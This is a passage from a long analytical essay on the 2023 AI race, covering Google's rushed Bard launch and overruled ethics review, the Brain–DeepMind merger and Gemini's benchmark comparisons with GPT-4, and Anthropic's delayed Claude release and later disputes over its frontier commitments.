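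Two years later, WIRED asked Google about similar claims. The company went further this time and said that no team with a role in approving or blocking launches had recommended against launching Bard.

Google's denial and Bloomberg's report can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because the denial covers only teams with a formal say over launches. If ethics reviews were mostly voluntary, the reviewers who thought Bard unready may have had no such say, so the denial would not cover their objection. On that reading, the denial is accurate but also rather damaging, since the people whose job was to look for harm could advise against a launch but not stop it. Google may also dispute that the reviewers ever made a firm recommendation. Gennai's statement doesn't settle the point, but it defends going ahead after the team's assessment, which would be odd if the team had raised no objection.

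### What it meant to call Bard an experiment

Calling Bard an experiment allowed Google to release it with known faults that would have held back a finished product, provided that users knew about them and the company kept working on them. The reviewers' finding that Bard was not ready therefore no longer ruled out a release. Pichai told employees on the day it opened that "things will go wrong".

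At launch, Google admitted people to Bard from a waitlist, only in the United States and Britain, and only in English. It could watch how they used the chatbot and correct it before letting in more. Google also kept Bard separate from its search engine, where it remained much more careful. As late as October 2023, it offered AI-written answers in search only to people in three countries who had opted in.

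But the label also makes Bard's testing window hard to measure. The senior leaders approved Bard on the understanding that pre-training, the main stage of training, would continue after the launch. Google was therefore testing a model that was still changing, which limited how much a test in February could show about the chatbot that people used in April.

Early users found faults, though mostly mild ones. On Bard's first day, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked whose side it took in the government's antitrust case against Google, and its reply expressed hope that the court would break up the company's monopoly. Google responded that Bard should not endorse a viewpoint on subjective topics. An Associated Press reporter who tried Bard that week saw none of the disturbing behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had likened another AP reporter to Hitler (Fortune, 2023). One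 reporter's conversation is weak evidence that the added guardrails had some effect. It doesn't show whether the reviewers were wrong to worry, because bias and bad advice are harder to notice in a single conversation than insults.

### How far to trust the insiders

Much of the coverage of this story repeats a few original reports. Windows Central, Futurism and InsideHook repeated Bloomberg's reporting on the overruled review or the fairness remark, and Android Authority's *Bard is 'cringeworthy' and 'worse than useless' Google employees claim* (2023) repeated its reporting on the staff complaints. Gennai's figure of 80 to 85 percent appears in several places but comes from a single report. CNBC first reported most of what other outlets published about staff meetings and memes in February and March. The code red was first reported by The New York Times, and the 100 days by WIRED.

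Copying also introduces mistakes. Prakash's article put the fall in Alphabet's value at $100 million, a thousandth of the real figure.

Most of the people who criticised the launch did so anonymously, and many were angry about the layoffs. Employees who had just lost colleagues were unlikely to be generous about a project their chief executive was asking them to help with during the working week. People who speak to reporters are also seldom a fair sample, since those who were content with the review had little reason to call Bloomberg. The number of employees who agreed with the "worse than useless" message would therefore be a poor measure of how bad Bard was.

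Leaked text or audio records the message's wording, Pichai's request for testers and the exchanges on 2 March, so the evidence for them does not depend on anyone's memory or anger. The overruling of the risk assessment is also well supported, because Gennai spoke about it under her own name and disputed only whether the decision was hers alone. The claims about motive are the weakest. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, one anonymous former employee said that ChatGPT had come out of nowhere and Google had no competing product. This is true of products but misleading about Google's position, since LaMDA had existed for more than a year.

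Bloomberg and WIRED both reported that Google hurried Bard because of competition, gave its safety reviewers less influence than usual, and went ahead over objections. Bloomberg published within a month of the launch, when memories were fresh and feelings were high. WIRED published two years later and interviewed Hsiao, who ran the project, on the record. Some former employees may well have spoken to both publications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were known to be different people.

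Documents could settle some of this, but fewer exist than one might expect. In a filing of 23 February 2023 in the search case, the Department of Justice (2023) complained that Google had for years encouraged employees to hold "history off" chats, which its systems deleted after 24 hours, and that staff used them for sensitive topics. The practice continued through the code red and the first two months of work on Bard, until early February 2023. The employees who discussed the Paris event had just noticed that they could no longer turn the history off, and within a day or so they had set up a WhatsApp group.

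### What GPT-4 could have changed

It is unclear exactly when Google started the 100 days, but it doesn't matter much. If they began on 1 December, the day after ChatGPT's release, they ended on 11 March. If they began on 21 December, when newspapers had already reported the code red, they ended on 31 March. Bard opened between those dates, on 21 March. On 6 February, Google had promised to open it to the public "in the coming weeks", and it had already chosen the model. GPT-4 may have made the launch a few days earlier or later, but Google would have launched Bard at about that time without it.

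Employees who explained the hurry attributed it to ChatGPT and Microsoft, not GPT-4. Most of the events they described, including the compulsory reassignment of staff, the botched advertisement and the request for testers, happened too early for GPT-4's release to have influenced them.

GPT-4 may still have influenced Bard's launch in two ways. First, Microsoft's new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, so anyone at Google who was alarmed by Bing in February was already reacting to that model. Bard was announced the day before Bing launched, so Bing's launch can't have prompted the announcement, but it could have strengthened Google's resolve to open Bard on time. Second, GPT-4 may have affected how Google's leaders responded to the risk assessment. Bloomberg dated Gennai's decision only to March. If the senior leaders met after GPT-4's release on March 14, they weighed their reviewers'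 objections just after OpenAI had shown how far ahead it was, when a delay would have looked worse than it had two weeks earlier. Minutes of that meeting, if they exist, would be the best evidence.

GPT-4 more plausibly influenced what Google did next. Google's main answer to the model was Gemini, a separate project, but it also kept speeding up work on Bard. Later in 2023 the Bard team had grown to several hundred people, according to The Information. Legal reviews of new features could take a day or less, and the team could prepare a feature in a week that might once have taken a quarter. The change invigorated some staff and startled others. The pressure still came from ChatGPT, whose success had helped raise OpenAI's annualized revenue to $1.3 billion, but by then ChatGPT's paying subscribers were using GPT-4.

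## Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind, and Gemini

On 20 April 2023, thirty days after Bard opened to the public, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The new unit's first big project was Gemini, a family of models that Google announced on 6 December 2023 and compared with GPT-4 on many tests. Of Google's actions that year, Gemini is the most likely to have been a response to GPT-4 itself and not just to ChatGPT, though people at Google had been pushing for something like it before GPT-4 came out.

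### Two laboratories, one owner

Brain developed inside Google, where Jeff Dean, who later ran the company's AI research, started working on neural networks in late 2011, as he recalled in a 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent company, and Google bought it in 2014. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had turned down a higher offer from Facebook. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

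DeepMind's founders did not want to be absorbed. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making the company independent again, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let it go. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* summarised this account from Mallaby's book. The founders' resistance probably explains much of why Google still had two laboratories nine years after the purchase.

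The two also had different reputations. DeepMind was famous for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct use in products. Google Research, the division that contained Brain, had invented the transformer, the model design behind both Bard and ChatGPT. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues had disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated how much models would improve simply by getting bigger.

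By 2022 both laboratories were building large models. Google Research had language models and separate multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and multimodal model, Flamingo. Brain's researchers had quotas of computing power. A former OpenAI vice-president who had also worked at Google blamed Google's slow progress on this system, because OpenAI would put everything into one model while Google gave everybody a share. Dean told Latent Space that he "would somewhat agree".

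Splitting chips between laboratories is wasteful because a language model's quality depends heavily on how much computing goes into training it. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, and training a good model takes all of them 100 days. If two laboratories get half each, both need 200 days, and the company ends up with two similar models. The laboratories can finish in 100 days only by training weaker ones. Splitting people between teams is also wasteful. Noam Shazeer, later one of Gemini's leaders, said in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that one unified team was much better than "five small, fragmented ones".

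### Who led what after the merger

Pichai put Hassabis in charge of Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and took charge of its most important technical projects. Google announced the first of these as "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which became Gemini. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, took over the rest of Google Research.

Two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer oversee large teams in his new role, which Pichai described as "elevated". Hassabis's colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu was to lead a new scientific board for the unit. The appointments appeared to favor DeepMind's managers, but the merger also ended much of the independence they had once fought for.

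Pichai and Hassabis both gave speed and safety as reasons for the merger. They said it would speed up the work by pooling researchers and putting Google's computing power behind them. Hassabis also wanted simpler decision-making, according to his note to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023). They were much vaguer about safety. Both promised to build AI "safely and responsibly", but neither named a new test, a new reviewer or a stricter standard. Pichai even listed responsible AI among the subjects that would stay with Google Research, outside the new unit.

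The safety argument has some merit, since one laboratory may well be easier to supervise than two. But the notes include a plan only for going faster, and offer just an assurance about safety. They came out the day after Bloomberg published its investigation of Google's safety and ethics reviews, which gave Pichai an obvious reason to include that assurance.

### When Google decided

Manyika says he urged the two laboratories to cooperate before ChatGPT existed. The joint plan for Gemini went to Google's board after ChatGPT's release.

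Dean traces Gemini to a memo in which he told colleagues that they "were being stupid" by fragmenting their resources. He proposed one team and one model, multimodal from the start. He chose the name partly because the laboratories were like twins coming together and partly after the NASA programme that prepared the way for Apollo. He did not date the memo in his Latent Space interview or in the joint interview with Gemini's other leaders. The rival projects he remembered included Chinchilla and Flamingo, both from 2022, and he was already helping to steer PaLM 2, Google's next language model, which suggests he wrote the memo in late 2022 or early 2023. Dean said that Google should probably release the memo, which might confirm the date.

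Another of Gemini's leaders, Oriol Vinyals, believes that the work started in early 2023. That February, Alphabet announced that it would move DeepMind's costs from "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact, to corporate costs. It made the change because other Alphabet businesses were using DeepMind's technology. This was only an accounting change, but it suggested closer integration at least two weeks before GPT-4's release.

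The Information first reported the joint project in March. Work had begun "in recent weeks", after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Gemini*. GPT-4 had been out for at most 17 days when the story appeared. The work could have started within that period, but "recent weeks" more naturally suggests February or early March, when employees were testing Bard and complaining about it.

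Hassabis's note of 20 April also suggests that Brain and DeepMind were cooperating before GPT-4's release on 14 March. He thanked Pichai, Dean and Manyika for working with him to coordinate their efforts "over recent months", and GPT-4 had been out for only 37 days, so the cooperation almost certainly began before the release. The two laboratories could have shared a project without merging, however, and nobody involved has said publicly when Google decided to merge them.

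### Did GPT-4 cause the merger or hasten it?

Unlike ChatGPT, GPT-4 gave Google's leaders a measure of how far behind they were and a definite target. PaLM 2, due within weeks, would score eight percentage points below GPT-4 on the MMLU exam benchmark. By late March the leaders presumably knew its results, and therefore knew that it would not close the gap. Reporters were already calling the joint project a GPT-4 rival. The Information reported, according to Ynetnews' *AI wars*, that the project pushed the laboratories to reconcile after years of hostility, and that most of their disagreements were over ethical oversight.

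Dean's argument about wasted chips, however, would have been just as strong without GPT-4. Around the time of the merger, about five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime", and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". He seems to have meant the threat to Google's search business from ChatGPT and the new Bing more than GPT-4's exam scores, although Bing did run on an early GPT-4. Mallaby dates the change in companies' incentives to when consumers embraced ChatGPT.

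GPT-4 may have hastened the merger but probably didn't cause it. ChatGPT had made cooperation urgent, and GPT-4 then made it hard to defend the half-measure of two laboratories sharing a model but keeping separate managers. A reasonable guess is that this brought the merger forward by a few weeks or months, since Google would probably have merged the laboratories in 2023 or soon after anyway. If a board paper turned up showing that Google had approved the full merger in February, before GPT-4's release, it would rule out even this small effect.

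### PaLM 2

Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, about eight weeks after GPT-4. In the abstract of its technical report, reproduced in *PaperGuide* (2026), Google reported that the model was better than the original PaLM at reasoning and at languages other than English, and that it needed less computing power. Google also reported stable results on its responsible-AI tests.

PaLM 2 was at most an early response to GPT-4, since Dean was working on it before Gemini began. Its largest version scored 78.4% on MMLU, about halfway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On competition-style mathematics it solved 34.4% of problems, against 52.9% for GPT-4. It roughly matched GPT-4 on school mathematics questions translated into other languages, scoring 74.7% to GPT-4's 74.5%. Google now had a model competitive with GPT-3.5, which was behind the original ChatGPT, but OpenAI's paying customers were moving to GPT-4.

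### Fewer papers, and chips for one model

In February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside Google. He had run his department like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Under the new rule, Google would publish a paper only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. One reason was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

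The concern was justified, given that ChatGPT is built on the transformer. Google restricted its papers a few weeks before OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4, so GPT-4 could not have been the cause. The two companies were becoming more secretive independently.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google had gone further, with a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI specialists work, think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. The timing of the departures fits that explanation, but rivals were also offering large sums, so the rules may explain only a small part of them. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes how companies that keep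 research private slow the exchange of ideas on which the field was built.

The Information reported that Gemini was using tens of thousands of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest version, across several data centres at once, at a significantly larger scale than PaLM 2. Putting so many chips into one model meant moving computing power away from other projects, which was the point of Dean's memo.

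Gemini drew on work from both sides of the merger. Google's Gemini Team (2023) reports in *Gemini* that it used the method from DeepMind's Chinchilla work to decide how much text to train on, and that Flamingo and Google's own image models inspired the model's approach to images. The team trained the model using Pathways, a system from Dean's side of the company. Separate labs could have borrowed these ideas from each other's papers, but pooling their chips would have been hard without a merger.

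### How Google compared Gemini with GPT-4

Gemini came in three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for everyday use at lower cost, and Nano for phones and other devices. When Google announced the family in December 2023, the public could not yet use Ultra, the version that Google claimed was better than GPT-4. Google reported that Ultra set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks and scored 90.04% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators give for human experts.

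Whether Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU depends on how one asks the questions.

| How the model answers | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Once, after seeing five example questions with answers | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |
| 32 times, with written reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 points |

In the first method, which is the usual one, the model receives five solved questions and then a new one, which it answers immediately. OpenAI had used this method for the score it published in March.

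For its headline score, Google had Ultra answer each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If the share of attempts that agreed on an answer met a set threshold, that answer counted. Otherwise, Google used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without written reasoning. With a threshold of 60%, for example, B would count if 24 of the 32 attempts (75%) chose it. If B were the most common answer but had only 12 attempts, the model's direct answer would count instead, even if it were C. Google chose the actual threshold using a separate set of questions.

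Repeated attempts help because mistakes in reasoning tend to lead to different wrong answers, while sound reasoning keeps reaching the right one. The fallback protects the model's score on questions where reasoning only makes its answers worse. The longer method raised Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9, enough to reverse their order. Google explained its choice by saying that Ultra was most accurate with this method. GPT-4's gain is also a little uncertain, because its first score came from OpenAI in March and Google measured the second in November, possibly on a changed model.

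Both methods are valid. The first row is the better guide for quick questions, where a chatbot gives one answer. The second row is closer to what each model can do when somebody pays for 32 attempts. Comparing a score from one row with a score from the other is misleading, and the Gemini Team came close to doing this when it set its 90.04% beside a previous record of 86.4%, which makes the lead look like 3.6 points. However, the team also published all four scores in the same table.

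Ultra's other leads over GPT-4 were mostly small. It solved 53.2% of the competition mathematics problems, compared with GPT-4's 52.9%. On HumanEval's programming problems, Ultra led by 74.4% to 67.0%, but GPT-4's figure was again the one from March. The lead shrank to one point, 74.9% to 73.9%, on a new set of programming problems that Google had kept off the web to keep the answers out of models' training data. GPT-4 stayed well ahead on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 95.3% to Ultra's 87.8%. The Gemini Team expressed some doubt about that test because a small amount of extra training on related web pages raised Ultra's score to 96.0% under a slightly different method.

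Ultra's clearest gains were on images. It scored 59.4% with one attempt on college-level questions that combine pictures and text, compared with 56.8% for GPT-4. Dean's plan for a model that was multimodal from the start should have helped with such questions.

In these results, Ultra roughly matched GPT-4 on text and did somewhat better on images. Google announced it nearly nine months after GPT-4's release and about sixteen months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. Google was still running new tests on GPT-4 in November, so the comparisons show that GPT-4 was the model Google was trying to beat by the end of the project, but they don't show why the project began. The Gemini Team was nearly as secretive as OpenAI had been, giving parameter counts only for the two small Nano models.

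### Google's position by 2026

Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future*, a year after the merger, that it had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". As Google's chief executive he had an interest in saying so, but later results supported him for a while. Late in 2025 Gemini 3 outperformed every rival, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was that "Google plus Demis counterpunched so effectively". By May 2026 Gemini had 900 million regular users, about the same as the figure OpenAI gave for ChatGPT, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *How Google is starting to win the AI race*.

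By August Google was behind again. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that three DeepMind engineers said the company had neglected coding. On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean left to found a start-up. Kavukcuoglu took over the unit with the lesser title of senior vice-president, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). A Google spokesperson denied that the two departures were connected.

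One of the engineers told Nolan that when something at Google is significantly underperforming, the usual remedy is "a huge reorg" and a reallocation of computing power. That also describes April 2023 fairly well, and it suggests that falling behind any strong competitor might have been enough to cause the merger. The second slump was short, and on 28 October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, though only selected users could use it.

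## Anthropic's Claude releases

Anthropic had a working chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release it. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded the company in early 2021 with six senior colleagues who had left with him. Anthropic launched the chatbot, Claude, on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, so GPT-4 can't have been the reason for building it. It is unclear what the delay achieved, since OpenAI seems to have hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumours of Anthropic's chatbot.

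### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public, according to the company's essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before GPT-4's release. Anthropic wrote that it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. It also wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Fear of a race probably also contributed to its decision to hold Claude back, though Anthropic did not quite say so.

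In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, Perrigo dated the decision to hold Claude back to the summer of 2022, when the company had roughly 50 employees. Amodei kept Claude in internal safety testing because he worried about triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut." In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the delay lasted roughly six months. He said Anthropic had been unsure how safe Claude was and whether it wanted to be the company that started a race.

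The dates in these accounts don't quite match. A model trained in the spring of 2022 and released in March 2023 was held back for more than nine months, not the six Amodei described. He may have been counting from about September, when Anthropic could first have had a product ready, or he may have been speaking loosely. Anthropic presumably kept improving Claude before the release, so the version customers got was probably not tested for that whole period.

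Fear of starting a race explains only part of Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that once another company had released its chatbot, the arms race had begun and Anthropic could release its own, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Claude came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, and Anthropic probably spent that time on customer trials and ordinary product work. Anthropic therefore held Claude back to avoid a race for about three months, if the delay began with the decision Perrigo described, and for eight or nine months at most.

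### The closed trial and the launch

During the closed trial, Quora offered Claude in its chatbot app, Poe. Anthropic quoted satisfied Poe users on launch day, so some of the public had evidently tried Claude before the launch. Notion used Claude in a writing assistant, and DuckDuckGo worked with Anthropic on short answers to search queries, drawn from Wikipedia and similar sources. Other early customers included an online tutoring company and Robin AI, which used Claude to suggest new wording for contracts.

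At launch, Anthropic offered two versions, Claude and a cheaper, faster one called Claude Instant. Customers had to request access, and Anthropic marketed the models mainly to businesses. It cited customer reports rather than test scores. Customers said Claude was easier to talk to, easier to steer and much less likely to produce harmful answers. One Poe user found it more conversational than ChatGPT.

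GPT-4 had made that the wrong comparison by the end of the day. Anthropic's essay of 8 March implied that Claude was still somewhat ahead of anything the public could use, though the gap had narrowed. If so, GPT-4 closed the gap within a week, and Anthropic could launch Claude, perhaps by luck, without being the company that advanced the public frontier.

### A longer memory than GPT-4's

Anthropic's most distinctive release that spring was a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. On 11 May, eight weeks after GPT-4's release, the company raised Claude's window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words (Anthropic, *Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). GPT-4's largest version could handle 32,768 tokens and ChatGPT about 4,000, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

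To demonstrate the longer window, Anthropic gave Claude Instant the full text of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed to make the narrator a software engineer at Anthropic. When asked what was different, the model found the change in 22 seconds. This was good advertising but a weak test, because a software engineer is conspicuous in a novel from 1925. The practical use was clearer, since a company could give Claude a long contract, an annual report or the transcript of a six-hour recording without splitting it up.

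OpenAI caught up in early November with GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic retook the lead on 21 November with Claude 2.1.

| Date in 2023 | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---:|
| 14 March | Claude | 9,000 |
| 14 March | GPT-4, largest version | 32,768 |
| 11 May | Claude, extended | 100,000 |
| Early November | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 |
| 21 November | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |

Writing as a customer, the developer Simon Willison (2023) said that GPT-4 Turbo had deprived Claude of "one of its key differentiators", and that Claude was now back. He was also pleased that Anthropic, besides trying to beat OpenAI's numbers, had copied one of its conveniences. Claude 2.1 supported OpenAI-style system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer gives the model.

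Claude 2.1 came out about two weeks after GPT-4 Turbo, which is too short a time to develop a model, so work on it must have been well under way before GPT-4 Turbo appeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) says that users had asked for a larger context window and that the new model made up facts significantly less often. At most, GPT-4 Turbo affected the release date and what the announcement emphasized. Events at OpenAI may also have affected them. Its board had dismissed Sam Altman four days before the release, and he returned the day after it. The Decoder noted the coincidence in its headline, *Anthropic releases its latest LLM Claude 2.1 as OpenAI self-destructs*.

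The larger window was also less useful than one might expect from its size. Anthropic gave Greg Kamradt, an outside tester, early access to Claude 2.1. He placed a single fact in a long document and asked the model to retrieve it, as he had done with GPT-4. DailyAI reported that Claude 2.1 became less accurate as the document grew and when the fact was near the middle. The release is consistent with a rush to announce a record, but also with a careful judgment that an imperfect long window was better than a short one.

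### Claude 2

Until July most people could use Claude only through another company's product. On 11 July Anthropic released Claude 2 and opened a website where anyone in the United States or Britain could talk to it. The website opened more than a year after Anthropic trained the first Claude and more than seven months after ChatGPT launched.

Anthropic compared Claude 2 with its own earlier models rather than with GPT-4. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) reports that the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 56.0% to 71.2%. OpenAI had reported 67.0% for GPT-4 in March. The four-point difference is hard to interpret because the companies ran their tests separately, four months apart, and possibly with different instructions to the model. On the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, Claude 2 scored 76.5%, up from 73.0%. GPT-3.5 had scored 50.3% the previous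 December. On school mathematics problems, Claude 2's score rose from 85.2% to 88.0%. Anthropic charged developers the same price as before, and reported that Claude 2 did twice as well as its predecessor on an internal test of harmful prompts.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Fast Company Middle East that Claude 2 felt like a more robust and powerful model but "not a step function increase". Outside commentators generally considered it weaker than GPT-4 overall, although it had a longer context window.

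The evidence that GPT-4 hurried any of these releases is mostly their timing, which is also consistent with steady improvement of an existing product. Anthropic mentioned neither GPT-4 nor OpenAI when it announced the longer context window in May or Claude 2 in July. But customers judged Claude against GPT-4, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for something GPT-4 did badly, and long documents were the obvious choice.

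### The fundraising plan

Anthropic was raising money in the same months. In an investor pitch that leaked that spring, the company argued that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". On 23 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million. Spark Capital led the investment, and Google, already a shareholder, also took part.

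The pitch is easier to understand alongside Anthropic's 8 March essay, in which the company wrote that AI was beginning to help with AI research. If better models help to build better models, a company's lead can grow by itself. Investors had just seen from GPT-4 how far ahead a company could get, though the argument doesn't depend on GPT-4.

The pitch is also an argument for hurrying. In an ordinary market, a company that falls behind this year can catch up next year, so it loses little by testing for another month, but a company that expects the lead to become permanent in 2026 has much more to lose. Anthropic may only have been telling investors what they like to hear, but the pitch was surprising from a company known for restraint.

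### The delay as a costly signal

The most careful defence of that reputation came in October 2023 in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. They proposed that companies and governments convince others of their intentions through costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to follow through.

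Suppose that holding back a chatbot costs a company $50 million in sales. A company that would pay up to $80 million to avoid a race will accept the loss, while one that would pay only $5 million won't. An outsider who sees a company hold back therefore learns something about its priorities. The outsider learns nothing from a press release about safety, because both companies can afford one.

Imbrie and colleagues described four ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the outset, for instance by building expensive testing facilities. It can take on installment costs, which it bears over time, such as continuing checks on its systems. It can also take on reducible costs, which it bears up front but may partly recover, as when it invests in models that are easier to interpret.

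"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper, classed Claude's delayed release as an installment cost. It argued that Anthropic gave up possible revenue by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, and so showed its willingness to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to provoke. It described OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as a less successful signal because the rush after ChatGPT overshadowed it.

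Amodei said in 2026 that the delay had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably given away the lead in consumer AI, and Perrigo thought it had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But nobody knew that in the summer of 2022. Even OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect its success. Anthropic, then a 50-person start-up, might also have struggled to serve millions of users. Because Anthropic could only guess at the value of what it was giving up, the delay is less convincing evidence of its priorities than knowingly giving up billions would have been.

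A larger problem with the delay as a signal is that outsiders read about the decision only in March 2023, when the delay was nearly over. Anthropic made no public promise in 2022 that it could have broken. The delay may have improved Anthropic's reputation afterwards, but it could hardly have reassured competitors while it lasted.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, although she wrote it for CSET. Praising a competitor at OpenAI's expense did not help her at OpenAI, which is some reason to think the praise was sincere. Altman reportedly tried to have her removed from the board over the paper. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, but its members had other complaints about him, and the paper was only a small part of the dispute.

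### Did holding Claude back slow the race?

OpenAI had heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot by mid-November 2022. Reuters reported in June 2026 (republished by Inside Retail) that the rumours led Altman to order a competing product as fast as possible. One person remembered a sudden sense that "we got to ship this in two weeks". Karen Hao had reported a similar link in her history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025).

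ChatGPT drew on work that OpenAI had begun before those two weeks. Some employees had been working on a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman had separately been working on a chat interface. At one point OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Reuters attributed these details to four unnamed people, some of whom may also have spoken to Hao. The account is still plausible because it explains why OpenAI, which had already trained GPT-4, would release a chatbot based on a weaker model.

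Whether Claude sped up or slowed the race depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had released Claude in late August 2022, the rush might have begun three months before ChatGPT. If Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, three and a half months after it actually released ChatGPT. Amodei can therefore be right that waiting gained the world "a few months", even if building Claude lost about as many. Both estimates are uncertain, because OpenAI had only considered the March date and an unknown start-up's chatbot might not have caused nearly as much excitement as ChatGPT.

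A rumour about Claude may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT fifteen weeks before GPT-4. That gap makes it possible to separate the effects of the two products. If OpenAI had kept to its March plan, they would have come out together. Google would presumably have declared its code red in the spring, and no one could have said which product caused it.

The rumour suggested to OpenAI that a rival was close, which in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is a reason to cut precautions. It apparently did not include the fact that Anthropic was waiting on purpose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may slow down when it can see a rival doing so, but OpenAI could not see that Anthropic was waiting, and by November it may no longer have been safe to assume that it was. A public announcement might have helped, but it would also have revealed that such a chatbot was possible, and OpenAI would still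 have had to trust a company founded by people who had quit OpenAI.

Still, the leaked rumours had a much milder effect than the launch of ChatGPT, because they hurried one competitor rather than the whole industry. Holding back a product that one rival knows about probably does slow a race until that rival acts, which in this case took about two weeks.

### Had Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier?

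Anthropic argued in its March 2023 essay that safety researchers need frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how a method's results change as models grow, and proving that large models are dangerous would require studying them. The company acknowledged that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It called its strategy a balancing act and did not promise to stay behind its competitors.

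Many people nevertheless believed that Anthropic had committed to holding back. One person who discussed the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022 thought afterward that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully. Amodei's public remarks suggested the same. On a podcast in March 2022, he said that Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead or building much bigger models than other companies. In 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of the previous winter, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else.

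The dispute began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo noted was by some measures the most capable publicly available system at the time. Critics accused the company of dropping a commitment without admitting it. They cited the leaked pitch as evidence that it had told investors something different from what it told people worried about safety. Defenders answered that Anthropic had talked about staying close to the frontier but had never said it would stay behind it, and that Claude 3 was only about as good as a model OpenAI had released a year earlier. An Anthropic employee said the original strategy was vaguer than either side supposed, and that the company had meant to think hard about each release and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work.

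The pitch and the private assurances could both have been sincere. A company could train the best models, keep them for research and sell weaker ones, and still be too far ahead to catch. But it is hard to believe that investors would have put hundreds of millions of dollars into products that were second-best by design. On the public record, the defenders are right that Anthropic never made the promise in writing. The critics' complaint is also fair, because the belief helped Anthropic attract support and employees, and the company did little to correct it.

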